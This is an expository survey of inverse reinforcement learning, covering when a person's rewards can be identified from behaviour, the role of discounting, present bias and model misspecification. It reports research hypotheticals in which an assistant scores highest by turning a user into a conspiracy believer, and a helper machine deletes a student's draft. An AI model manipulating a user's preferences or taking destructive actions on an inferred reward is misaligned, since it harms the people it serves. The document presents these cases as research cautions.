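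Observing someone with the same rewards but a different discount factor can replace observing the second environment. If that person cared only about tonight, they would study on 27% of evenings even if the course worked, and seeing this would give the observer the same information. The observer has to know both discount factors, and estimating them is a separate problem.

This remedy assumes that the rewards are the same in both environments. But a course may be more tedious because it is useless. If studying were worth −2 in the useless course and −1 in the real one, the observer would infer −2 for both and could not detect the mistake from the data. In this example, the observer can only check whether skilled people divide their time between the piano and the organ in the same way in both environments, as the assumption requires.

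The students must also know that their environment has changed. If they hadn't noticed that the course teaches nothing, they would still study on 64% of evenings. The observer would then conclude that they find studying more pleasant than resting.

### How different the environments must be

Cao and colleagues' definition makes it hard to tell whether a given pair of environments is value-distinguishing. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the definition into a test that a computer can run. The observer puts the coefficients of the linear equations into a matrix and computes its rank, which is the number of independent equations. With two environments and n states, the reward can be recovered up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1. The study-or-rest example has two states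 and three independent equations, so it passes. With three environments, the required rank is 3n − 1.

Small differences between environments can be enough to recover the reward. Rolland and colleagues simulated a grid of 100 squares in which a traveller's moves sometimes went in a random direction. They could recover the reward by observing one expert in a grid where this happened 20% of the time and another in a grid where it happened 40% of the time. They also tried 100 pairs of randomly generated environments with 18 states each, and could recover the reward from every pair.

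But Rolland and colleagues prove that an observer cannot fully identify the reward, however many experts they watch, whenever part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, including the person's actions. A student may be miserable on every rainy evening, but subtracting 5 from the reward for every action in the rain doesn't change what the student chooses in any environment. In a standard model of a firm's investment, where productivity rises and falls by chance, the rank was 552 instead of the required 799.

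Rolland and colleagues could still recover the firm's reward by assuming that it was a weighted sum of three features: sales, existing capital and new investment. This left only three weights to find, and two environments were enough to determine them exactly. But the observer has to choose the right features, and a wrong choice may still produce a single answer that looks certain.

The rank test also doesn't measure how much data the observer needs. Suppose the second course works nine times in ten instead of never. The two environments still pass the test, but people study on 63.9% of evenings in the first and 63.3% in the second. If the observer overestimates the second rate by one percentage point, the inferred difference between studying and resting changes from −1 to about +1.7. If the second course never works, the same error changes it only to −0.95.

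Cao and colleagues therefore recommend checking that the equations are well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data produce only small errors in the solution. When the transition probabilities are estimated, tiny errors in them can also make dependent equations look independent. To guard against this, Rolland and colleagues require the equations to be further from being dependent than those errors could account for. Their bound on the errors roughly halves each time the sample quadruples.

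### Environments that the observer chooses

An observer who can design the environments a person acts in can learn much faster. Amin and Singh studied this for a person who plans perfectly and whose rewards depend only on the state. A series of experiments can reveal everything about that person's rewards except their unit and an added constant.

The experimenter first looks for the best and worst states. To do this, the experimenter pairs up the states and lets the person stay in the current state or switch to its partner. Staying shows that the current state is at least as good as its partner. One experiment can test all the pairs at once and eliminate half the candidates, so finding the best of 1,000 states takes ten experiments, and finding the worst takes another ten.

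In each remaining state, the experimenter then offers the person a choice between staying there for good and taking a gamble that ends in either the best state or the worst. If the person is indifferent between staying and a 30% chance of the best state, that state's reward is 30% of the way from the worst to the best. The experimenter adjusts the odds after each choice, halving the range of possible rewards. Seven more experiments, each covering all the states, locate every reward to within 1% of the full range, bringing the total to 27 experiments for 1,000 states.

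Amin and Singh consider this much control unrealistic. A psychologist can move the walls of a maze but can't make a mouse jump from one corner to another. Moving the walls can still help show what the mouse likes. A mouse that always takes the shortest path to square x may or may not also like square y, which lies on the way. If the psychologist rearranges the walls so that x is eleven steps away and y only four, the mouse's choice shows how the two compare.

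When an experimenter has a limited set of environments, Amin and Singh recommend choosing the one guaranteed to rule out the most reward functions, then repeating this after each observation. They prove that this needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible plan. They also tested how much can be learned from a single maze, using simulated mazes of 100 squares in which one square was worth 10 and five were worth 1. Even with the best single-maze method they found, the estimated value of at least one square was off by more than 5.

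Changing the payoffs, like changing the environment, can narrow the reward down. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the reward into a part that belongs to the person and a part that belongs to the task, which the observer can set. In the course that teaches nothing, a perfect planner would start studying once the payment for an evening of study exceeded 1. The observer can find that threshold by repeatedly halving the range of offers. This also fixes the unit of the reward, because the observer knows the size of each payment. In the paper's setting, the number of tasks needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the number of states.

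"Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning" also considers a machine that cannot choose its tasks. The machine proposes a policy for each task, and it makes a mistake if the policy's loss is greater than ε, the most the person will accept. The person then demonstrates a better policy. Repeating a task teaches the machine nothing new, but it also gives the machine no chance to make new mistakes. With d unknown rewards, the paper's method makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes. This guarantees good performance, although the machine may never learn the full reward.

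### A person's own rewards and their concern for others

People sometimes act for someone else's benefit. A student who learns the piano to please a flatmate may behave just like one who enjoys playing. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) represents this by adding λ times the average reward of the others in the group to each person's own reward. A selfish person has a λ of 0, someone who cares about the others' average reward as much as their own has a λ of 1, and a spiteful person has a negative λ.

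Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that observing a single group leaves the rewards ambiguous, even if the observer knows everyone's λ. Their remedy is to observe the same people in different groups. Other people's actions affect what happens next, so changing a person's companions changes that person's environment. If each person appears in two groups that differ enough to pass a version of the rank test, the observer can recover every λ exactly and everyone's own rewards up to a constant. This requires only one more person than a group holds, so three people taking turns working in pairs would be enough.

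They tested this on simulated agents, measuring errors in λ on a scale where random guessing scores 1. In random games with three players, their best method had an error of 0.024 with several groups and 0.352 with one, using the same total amount of data. Another method had an error of 0.059 with one group, so extra groups are not always as important in practice as the theory suggests.

Three selfish or mildly spiteful cooks worked in pairs in a simulated kitchen. Villin and Dimitrakakis inferred each cook's own rewards and used them to train artificial partners with any chosen level of altruism. These partners behaved almost exactly like partners trained on the true rewards. With a competing method that used data from only one pair, making the partner more altruistic didn't help the cook and sometimes made things worse.

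The proof assumes that people know one another's rewards and have the same λ towards everyone. But people usually care more about friends than about strangers, so λ would change with the group, which is a serious problem for the method.

### Predictions that don't need the exact reward

Observers can often answer their question without any of these remedies. Van der Laan and colleagues show that log π can replace the true reward for measuring how much better one policy is than another in the same environment. With the true rewards, studying at once is worth 3.5 to an unskilled student, and never studying is worth 0. With log π as the reward, the two policies are worth −6.69 and −10.19, so the difference is still 3.5. Potential shaping changes both totals by the same amount because both policies start from the same state. Van der Laan and colleagues also provide confidence intervals for such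 comparisons that remain valid when the observer uses flexible machine-learning methods to estimate the policy and the transition probabilities.

Predictions of behaviour vary more. The table compares the study rates that the original and rival rewards predict after four changes to the example.

| Change | Original reward | Rival reward |
|---|---|---|
| Students receive a payment worth 1 for each evening of study | 67% | 67% |
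| The organ breaks, leaving only the piano | 36% | 36% |
| The evening's study has half its former reward or cost, but teaches as much | 66% | 57% |
| The course stops teaching the skill | 27% | 97% |

Like the payment, the broken organ doesn't help tell the two rewards apart, because the remaining actions keep their rewards and consequences. Halving the reward for studying does help, because the effect depends on whether that reward was positive or negative. The original student, whose reward for studying is negative, studies more because it becomes less tedious, while the rival enjoys it less and so studies less.

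Even a change in the transition probabilities can be safe if the observer has already seen enough similar changes. Rolland and colleagues proved that such a change is safe exactly when watching people in the new environment would not narrow down the reward any further. They tested this on a grid where the wind sometimes pushed a traveller off course. The traveller couldn't influence the wind, so the reward was impossible to recover fully. But after observing experts under four wind patterns, the researchers could predict the best behaviour under a new one.

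Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin tested a prediction of this kind against an experiment. A Mexican programme paid families to keep their children in school, and the government introduced it in some randomly chosen villages before others. Todd and Wolpin fitted a model of parents' decisions to families who were not receiving the payments. They could still estimate the effect of money because children who attend school give up wages, and those wages varied. The model predicted fairly well how the payments changed attendance in the villages that got them first.

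This is good evidence that such models can forecast the effect of a new policy, but weaker evidence about why parents value school. A payment for attendance is like the payment for studying in the table, so a model in which parents enjoy having their children at school could make the same forecast as one in which they care only about the children's later prospects.

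## Discounting and the estimate of long-term value

Children's future earnings can explain why their parents send them to school, but only if the parents give enough weight to events many years away. Most of the methods described so far assume that this weight, the discount factor γ, is known, although in practice the observer usually has to guess it.

An evening of music with a reward of 0.5, repeated every evening from tonight on, has a total value of 0.5/(1 − γ), which is 1 if γ is 0.5, 5 if γ is 0.9 and 50 if γ is 0.99. People choose by totals like these, so an impatient person who gets a large reward from something can make the same choice as a patient person who gets a small one. An observer who overestimates someone's patience will therefore underestimate how much they enjoy what they are working towards.

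### One study rate, four explanations

Suppose the observer again sees unskilled people study on 64% of evenings, and knows that studying has a reward of −1 and resting a reward of 0. We can repeat the earlier calculation with Hotz and Miller's formula, but leave γ as a symbol. The share of evenings spent resting gives V(unskilled) = 1.019/(1 − γ). The ratio of studying to resting gives V(skilled) − V(unskilled) = 1.571/γ. From the even split between piano and organ we then get

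r(use the skill) = 0.326 + 1.571 × (1 − γ)/γ

For any γ above 0, there is a reward that fits the behaviour perfectly. A γ of 0 also fits if we drop the assumption that studying is tedious. A person with a γ of 0 cares only about tonight, and studies on 64% of evenings because studying itself has a reward of 0.57. The table shows what each explanation predicts if the textbook gets worse and works only one time in four, or if someone pays students an amount worth 1 for each evening of study.

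| Assumed γ | Study | Use the skill | Study rate, bad textbook | Study rate, with payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.90 | 38% | 76% |
| 0.9 | −1 | 0.50 | 51% | 67% |
| 0.99 | −1 | 0.34 | 62% | 64% |
| 0 | 0.57 | Could be anything | 64% | 83% |

An observer's estimate of how much people enjoy an evening of music is nearly four times as high if the observer assumes a γ of 0.5 rather than 0.9. But the estimated total value of a lifetime of such evenings rises with γ, from 3.8 at 0.5 to 5 at 0.9 and 34 at 0.99. Two observers could therefore disagree about how much people care about music, and which of them gave the higher estimate would depend on whether they meant one evening or a lifetime of them.

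The predictions differ because patient people mind delay less. If the textbook often fails, they lose little by trying again tomorrow. They can also collect the payment tomorrow, so it hardly affects tonight's choice. The predicted response to a payment, described earlier as safe, is therefore safe only if the observer has the right γ.

### When choices reveal the discount factor

Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 paper on anchor actions also shows that observed choices alone can't determine γ, even once the observer has fixed the anchors. Abbring and Daljord explain in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) that each γ from 0 up to (but not including) 1 then has exactly one set of rewards that fits the data. Researchers therefore usually pick a plausible value, such as 0.95. But estimates of people's discount factors vary a lot between populations and kinds of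 choice, so a value that suits one setting may be wrong in another.

To estimate γ, the observer needs something that changes the future without changing tonight's reward. Replacing the good textbook with the bad one would work, provided the two are equally tedious. Economists call this kind of assumption an exclusion restriction. If students study on 51% of evenings with the bad book, the table indicates a γ of 0.9.

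Abbring and Daljord show that a restriction of this kind leads to an equation in which γ is the only unknown. Under mild conditions, the equation has a finite number of solutions if values very close to 1 are excluded, but it can have more than one. In their example with three states and two actions, the same choices fit a γ of 0.34 and a γ of 0.95. At the lower γ, the person cares less about the future, but the future depends more on the choice. The ambiguity disappears in problems where a later action can erase the effects of today's choice. For instance, replacing a bus engine resets its mileage whatever the manager did the month before.

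American prescription drug insurance is a real example. In the data that Abbring and Daljord describe, patients paid 25% of the cost of additional drugs until their total for the year reached $2,510, and then paid the full cost up to $5,726. A patient who ignored the future would cut back only after reaching $2,510, while one who looked ahead would start earlier, even though today's prescription still had the same price. If patients' need for a drug doesn't depend on how much they have already spent, the size of the early cutback is evidence about γ.

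Errors in the anchors cause errors in the estimate of γ. Suppose the observer uses resting and playing the organ as anchors. The observer doesn't know how tedious studying is, only that it is equally tedious with both books. With the organ's true reward of 0.5, the two study rates give a γ of 0.9. If the observer thinks the organ is worth 0.6, the same rates give 0.80. If the observer sets it to 0, no γ fits, which shows that one of the assumptions is wrong.

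A known end date can also help observers estimate γ. For the student who was about to move abroad, they can use the last evening to estimate how tedious studying is, then use the study rates with two and three evenings left to determine both γ and the reward for playing. If γ were 0.5, a higher reward for playing could still produce the 45% seen with two evenings left, but the rate with three evenings left would be 51% instead of 56%. Observers would need a lot of data to detect a difference of five percentage points reliably.

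*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) considers several experts who share a reward function but have different, unknown discount factors. For example, doctors in an intensive care unit may agree on what is good for a patient but differ in how soon they take the patient off a ventilator. Cao and colleagues showed that two such experts can be enough to recover the reward if the observer knows their discount factors. If the observer assumes the wrong discount factors, either no reward explains all the experts' behavior or exactly one does, up to a constant, and that one may be wrong.

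Yao and colleagues tried every combination of discount factors, in steps of 0.01, in three small simulated environments. With three experts, a reward could fit the experts' behavior only under the true discount factors. They tested two experts in only one environment, where every pair of discount factors had a reward that fitted perfectly, but about 40% of those rewards did badly on new tasks. Rawat and Rust cite this work as showing that observing experts with different horizons identifies both rewards and discount factors, but the evidence is limited to these simulations, and Yao and colleagues leave the general conditions for identification to future work.

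### Preference reversals

So far, each extra evening of delay has reduced a reward's value by the same proportion. This is called exponential discounting, and people who discount this way stick to their plans. If they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, they will still prefer to wait on day 30, because the two sums are always one day apart.

Many people don't discount exponentially. Hyperbolic discounting, a common model of what they do instead, gives a reward after a delay of d a weight of 1/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience. With k = 1 and d in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so someone choosing between that and $100 now takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23 today and $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44, so the same person plans to wait for the larger sum. On the thirtieth day they change their mind and take the $100. Exponential discounting is the only kind that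 never leads to such reversals, a result that goes back to the economist Robert Strotz in 1955.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates the consequences with a gym membership. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30, and going home 0. Each step takes one unit of time, and k is 1. Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks better than going home. After buying, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

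What the person does depends on how they deal with this conflict:

- A resolute person keeps to the original plan, and buys the membership and exercises.
- A naive person doesn't foresee the change of mind, and buys the membership but never exercises.
- A sophisticated person foresees it and goes straight home.

All three have the same rewards and discounting. An observer who assumed exponential discounting and perfect planning would have to conclude that the naive person doesn't mind paying for a membership they never use, and could conclude that the sophisticated person thinks fitness isn't worth the effort.

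The study-or-rest example shows the size of the error under softmax choice. Suppose the student has the original rewards and a γ of 0.9, but is also present-biased, giving everything after tonight only 0.7 of its usual weight. If the student is naive and expects the bias to be gone from tomorrow on, the chance of studying tonight is 52%. The student expects it to be 64% tomorrow, but when tomorrow comes it is 52% again. An observer who knows the rewards for studying and resting, and assumes ordinary discounting with a γ of 0.9, would mistake this procrastination for a weaker liking for music and infer a reward of 0.17 for playing it, about a third of the true 0.50.

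In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) studied whether an observer could also estimate the bias. They considered sophisticated people with two discount parameters, the present-bias factor β (0.7 for the student) and an ordinary discount factor δ. Without further restrictions, every pair of values fits the data. With two exclusion restrictions, only a finite number of pairs fit. Even then, the data give a precise estimate of β times δ but poor estimates of each separately, because a change in one can largely offset a change in the other in the equations.

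Abbring and colleagues suggest looking directly for preference reversals, or for people who limit their own future options without being paid to. Someone who locks away savings to avoid spending them next month probably expects to be tempted. Looking for such commitments would identify only people who foresee their own lapses, since a naive person sees no reason to lock anything away.

### Inferring a preference from a lapse

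*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) builds hyperbolic discounting into Bayesian IRL. It starts with someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

The method gives a posterior probability to every combination of preferences, discounting strength, noise level and planner type. The planner may be naive or sophisticated, or may not discount at all, and the method can also allow for false beliefs. Each place to eat has an immediate reward and a delayed one, so a doughnut can be tempting at the counter but the worse choice overall.

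In the main example, Alice sets off on the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A simple preference for either place doesn't explain this well. If she preferred the café, she would have walked past the shop, and if she preferred doughnuts, she would have gone to another branch that was closer to where she started. Her route makes sense if she is naive, meaning that she doesn't foresee the temptation. She must like the café more than the doughnuts, or she wouldn't have set off towards it, but not so much more that she could resist the shop. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, so she foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop.

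Evans and colleagues then considered a person who ate doughnuts twice and took Beth's detour to the café once. Their model gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and could account for the detour only as a random mistake. Of 50 people who judged the same three episodes, 54% thought the person preferred the café.

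One percentage is a degree of belief and the other is a share of people, so they are less similar than they look. The margin of error is seven points either way, so the judges may have been evenly split. But if they had simply assumed that people prefer what they choose most often, nearly all of them would have answered doughnuts, so the result is good evidence that they did not simply assume this.

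Background knowledge also affected people's explanations. In another experiment, 120 people first saw evidence that the person liked the café, and they rated temptation as the best explanation for Alice's route. When a smaller group wrote their own explanations without this evidence, they mentioned temptation less often than a plain preference or a false belief. These results don't show that the judges were right, since Alice and Beth are imaginary. Evans and colleagues wanted a better standard than human judgement for testing such methods.

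### Recovering what a consistent person would want

Skalse and Abate prove that an observer usually can't infer a present-biased person's rewards from behaviour alone well enough to work out what that person would do without the bias. This is true even if the observer has unlimited data and knows exactly how the person discounts.

The analysis covers softmax versions of the resolute, naive and sophisticated planners, in environments that always end within a fixed number of steps. For naive and sophisticated planners, the ambiguity is a form of potential shaping, but it has no simple formula like the one for exponential discounting. The observer has to find the shaped rewards by working backwards from the end of the process.

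This ambiguity matters only when the observer applies the inferred rewards with a different kind of discounting. A person with k = 1 gives a reward one step later half the weight of the same reward now. Skalse and Abate show that for every γ other than 0.5, some other reward function fits this person's behaviour equally well but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting with that γ. This holds in any environment where the person's actions can affect which state comes next, which includes almost every case of interest.

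The same thing happens if we change only γ in the study-or-rest example. The original student and the rival who loves the course behave identically with a γ of 0.9. With a γ of 0.5, the original would study on about 42% of evenings and the rival on 88%. To predict what the student would choose if they were more or less patient, an observer first has to find out which student it is.

The theorem doesn't show how large the error will be in practice, and the remedies from the previous section, such as anchors and a second environment, may still help. However, a better model of discounting won't remove the ambiguity by itself. It lets the observer explain a choice as a lapse, but the observer still needs other evidence to establish what the person would have preferred.

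### Rewards that change over time

All of this assumes that the reward function stays the same and that only the person's view of it changes as events get closer. But thirst, tiredness and boredom can change the reward too. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, developed a method for estimating rewards that change over time and applied it to mice exploring a dark maze with 127 junctions and end points. Two groups of ten mice moved freely for seven hours. One group was thirsty and could find water at one end point, while the other had not gone without water and had none in the maze.

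A separate reward for every place at every moment would give the observer far too many unknowns. Ashwood and colleagues therefore describe the reward as a mixture of a few fixed "goal maps", each of which says how rewarding every place is for one purpose:

reward of place s at time t = Σ (weight of map k at time t) × (reward of place s on map k), summing over the maps

The method assumes that the weights change slowly over time. It alternates between improving the maps and improving the weights, using a softmax planner at each step. For the thirsty mice, it found one map centred on the water and another centred on home. For the other group, it found a map for exploring. In a simulation with known maps and weights, it recovered both accurately.

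They chose γ by testing which value best predicted held-out journeys. Magnac and Thesmar's result means that this can't work if the reward is unrestricted. It can work here because the rewards depend only on place and come from a small number of maps, but the estimate of γ is only as accurate as those restrictions.

The assumption that wants change slowly is also essential. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that if rewards can vary over time, the usual ambiguity can arise again at every step. An observer could explain any sequence of evenings by saying that the student felt like studying on some and not on others, which would not help predict the next evening. The paper proposes other restrictions, such as looking for the explanation with the fewest changes of reward. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*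 (2023) also assumes sudden switches between goals instead of gradual change. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025) adds that an animal's choices may depend on where it has been as well as where it is.

We can often describe a changing reward as a fixed one. If we include thirst in the state, a mouse can have a single reward function in which water is worth more when it is thirsty. The two descriptions differ in what the mouse foresees. In Ashwood and colleagues' model, the mouse plans at each moment as if its present wants will last forever. A mouse with thirst in its state would expect to become thirsty, so it would value being near water before it wanted any. This difference may matter little for short trips through a maze, but foreseeing later needs is most of the problem for a person saving for retirement.

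### Whose valuation it is

People's preferences can also change so that they disagree with their former selves. In an example from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. Her choices at each time are evidence of what she wanted then, and an observer who pools them will estimate an average preference that she may never have held.

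Including Alice's state of mind in the model would make her behaviour easier to predict, but Carroll and colleagues point out that it wouldn't settle which of her preferences to judge the outcome by. They compared eight options, including the person's initial preferences, their final ones, and whatever they prefer at each moment, and found that each had a serious flaw when the assistant could influence the person. Using initial preferences can lock people into views they would have outgrown, while using the preferences held at each moment can reward the assistant for changing them. In another example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would enjoy them once he believed them. Showing him the first one scores -100 and each later one scores 100, so over three or more steps the assistant gets the highest total by turning him into a believer.

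The most cautious of the eight answers lets the assistant act only in ways that every possible version of the person would consider at least as good as doing nothing. In Bob's case, the assistant can only do nothing. Carroll and colleagues also note that the same numbers could describe an influence most people would welcome. A student who dislikes music and comes to love it through practice has preferences structured much like Bob's. We see the two cases differently because of what we think of music and conspiracy theories, and no reward function inferred from behaviour contains that judgement.

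A similar problem arises in the study-or-rest example, where the observer inferred the reward for using the skill almost entirely from people who didn't yet have it. Suppose learning to play also changes people's taste, so that an evening of music is worth 0.5 to an unskilled student deciding whether to study and 1 to a skilled student. The observer would still infer 0.5. Skilled people would keep dividing their evenings equally between the piano and the organ, so the observer couldn't tell from their choices that they now enjoyed both twice as much.

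## When people do not choose as the model assumes

People misjudge how long a task will take, look only a few steps ahead, overlook options and change their methods as they learn. A mismatch between how a person chooses and the behavioural model an observer assumes is called misspecification. Some misspecification is unavoidable, since a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would, as Skalse and Abate point out, settle many of the main questions in psychology and decision science. Observers therefore need to know which mismatches matter.

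If people's errors are random and follow the softmax rule, an observer who collects more records gets closer to the true reward. Systematic errors are worse because they go in the same direction every time, so the observer mistakes them for preferences.

Suppose the student in the example considers only tonight and tomorrow, and plans again each evening. The true rewards are still −1 for studying, 0 for resting and 0.5 for playing music, and γ is 0.9. This student studies on 45% of evenings instead of 64%, because most of the benefit of the skill comes after tomorrow. An observer who knows the first two rewards and assumes that the student plans ahead indefinitely will infer a reward of −0.01 for music. The observer will conclude that the student doesn't care about music, and more evenings of data would only make that conclusion look more certain.

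### Every behaviour has a planner and a reward

The obvious remedy of inferring the person's way of planning along with the reward needs more than behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is a planner, meaning any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and blind spots. The observer sees only the policy, p(R), and has to infer both p and R from it.

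Any reward function can be part of such a pair. For any policy and any R, there is a planner that ignores R and always produces that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann list three simple pairs that fit whatever a person does:

- The person wants nothing, and follows the policy out of pure habit.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for each action they actually take and 0 for any other, and a greedy planner picks the best immediate reward.
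- The person gets −1 for each action they actually take and 0 for any other, and a planner picks the worst immediate reward.

A fourth construction causes more trouble. It reverses both halves of the true pair, giving the person the reward −R and a planner that treats every reward as its opposite. The two minus signs cancel, so the behaviour stays the same. The original student dislikes studying, likes music and plans sensibly, while the reversed student enjoys studying (+1), dislikes music (−0.5) and plans to get as little reward as possible. Both study on 64% of evenings.

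Observing the student in other environments separated the original student from the rival who loved the course, but it can't separate the original student from the reversed one. Both study on 27% of evenings in the course that teaches nothing, and they would match in any other environment too. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay on the same result, notes that two theories with identical predictions keep the same relative probability whatever the data. An observer who starts out thinking the original student is a thousand times more likely than the reversed one will still think so after any number of evenings, so that ratio has to come from something other than the student's observed behavior.

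A machine cannot protect itself by choosing a cautious policy either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure its loss by regret, which is the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy the machine follows. If any reward function might be the true one, then for every policy there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible.

### Why simplicity does not pick out the right pair

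When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

1. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, and that takes only a short extra instruction. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Each of the three simple pairs consists of the policy plus a short instruction, so all three are close to the minimum.
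3. Reversing the true pair adds only two minus signs, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the true one.
4. The true pair is probably much more complicated than the minimum, because it has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes.

The fourth step is a conjecture based on indirect evidence. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. To describe fully what these people want, we would have to know how much of each offer was due to bias. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. American and Indian participants gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and some participants in another study changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

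Program length also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest description, so the argument covers only "reasonable" languages, a term with no agreed definition. The third step also needs a reasonable language, but it doesn't depend on the conjecture. In any language that can express a reversal briefly, the reversed pair is nearly as simple as the true one, even if the true pair is the simplest. Acting on the reversed pair would mean doing the opposite of everything the person wants. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't change the result.

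### How far modest assumptions go

People nevertheless infer what others want all the time, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They call these assumptions normative, because behaviour alone can't establish them, and hope that a small number will be enough.

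One such assumption, that students like money, lets the observer rule out the reversed student. Suppose the observer offers a payment worth 1 unit of reward for each evening of study. The original student's study rate would rise from 64% to 67%. A reversed student who likes money would avoid earning it, so the rate would fall to 60%. But the rate would also rise to 67% for a reversed student who dislikes money, so the test depends on the assumption.

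Subtler errors are harder to rule out. The table shows how each of three students would respond to the payment. The three find studying equally tedious and study equally often.

| How the student plans | Reward for music | Study rate | Study rate with payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead indefinitely, γ = 0.9 | −0.01 | 45% | 50% |
| Tonight and tomorrow only, γ = 0.9 | 0.50 | 45% | 61% |
| Ahead indefinitely, γ = 0.5 | 0.69 | 45% | 61% |

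If the observer knows what the payment is worth, and students plan in the same way with and without it, the observer can use it to tell the student who is indifferent to music from the other two, but not to tell short-sighted planning from impatience. Each assumption rules out some explanations, and the observer needs a list of plausible ways of planning to decide which experiments to run.

Evidence about how someone reached a decision can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who calls when her opponent bets very confidently. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites. Someone who could see her calculation would know whether she had relied on the cards or on his manner,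 provided they could tell which part of the calculation represented each.

### Learning the biases from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner with a neural network. Their motivating example is a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Under a model with only random noise, two explanations are possible, and the observer can't distinguish them: the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A model that assumes the wrong bias can do worse. If the observer attributes the student's behavior to a weakness for immediate rewards, it will conclude that the student enjoys working late nights, and a machine trying to help might delete the draft so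 that the student can write it again.

Shah and colleagues avoided the impossibility result by assuming that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, and by adding one of two other assumptions. In the first version, the observer knows the reward in some tasks. The observer trains the network on those tasks to imitate the person's planning, then holds the network fixed while searching for the rewards that explain behaviour in the other tasks. In the second version, the observer knows none of the rewards but assumes that the person is close to optimal, because the network could otherwise settle on the reversed pair.

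They tested both versions on simulated travellers in small grids. Some travellers gave in to nearby temptations, some were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them, and some could see only a few steps ahead. Learning the planner sometimes gave better estimates of the rewards than assuming the wrong one. But the network only approximated planning, and its errors worsened the estimates far more than learning the biases improved them, even when the observer knew some of the rewards. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person did better.

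That drawback comes from the 2019 network, not the impossibility result, so a better network could reduce it. The assumption that people plan alike across tasks is a more lasting problem. Shah and colleagues call it strong, since people probably use different rules of thumb in different areas of life. They recommend combining flexible learning with what psychologists already know about biases.

### Which errors each model tolerates

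An observer whose model of choice is somewhat wrong needs to know which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate consider an observer who assumes people follow one rule of choice when they follow another. They call the assumed rule robust to the real one if every reward the observer might infer is still good enough. The lenient standard requires an inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and the strict standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

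| Assumed model | Errors tolerated on the lenient standard | Errors tolerated on the strict standard |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect planning | None | None |
| Softmax choice over ordinary values, as in Bayesian IRL | Any rule that gives every action some chance and makes the best actions the most common | A wrong noise scale |
| Reward plus causal entropy | A wrong noise scale, and others with no simple description | A wrong noise scale |

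Skalse and Abate's plain-language summary, *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), places the entropy model between the other two.

A wrong noise scale changes the size of the inferred values but not their order. Suppose students' choices are twice as noisy as the observer thinks. With the original rewards, they study on 57% of evenings. An observer who knows the rewards for studying and resting then infers 0.31 for music instead of 0.50, and estimates that studying at once is worth 1.75 more than never studying, half the true 3.5. The observer still recommends the right policy but would misjudge how much to pay for a better textbook.

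The softmax model allows for inconsistent choices, but it assumes that people choose the better action more often than the worse one. The naive, present-biased student from the previous section studies on 52% of evenings, so an observer who uses the Bayesian IRL rule correctly concludes that studying is better. The short-sighted student studies on only 45%, so the same observer wrongly concludes that resting is better.

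Errors about the discount factor or the transition probabilities are more serious. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the three models is robust to any such error, however small, on either standard. The inferred reward function can be at least 0.5 away from the true one on their distance scale of 0 to 1, which they regard as very large.

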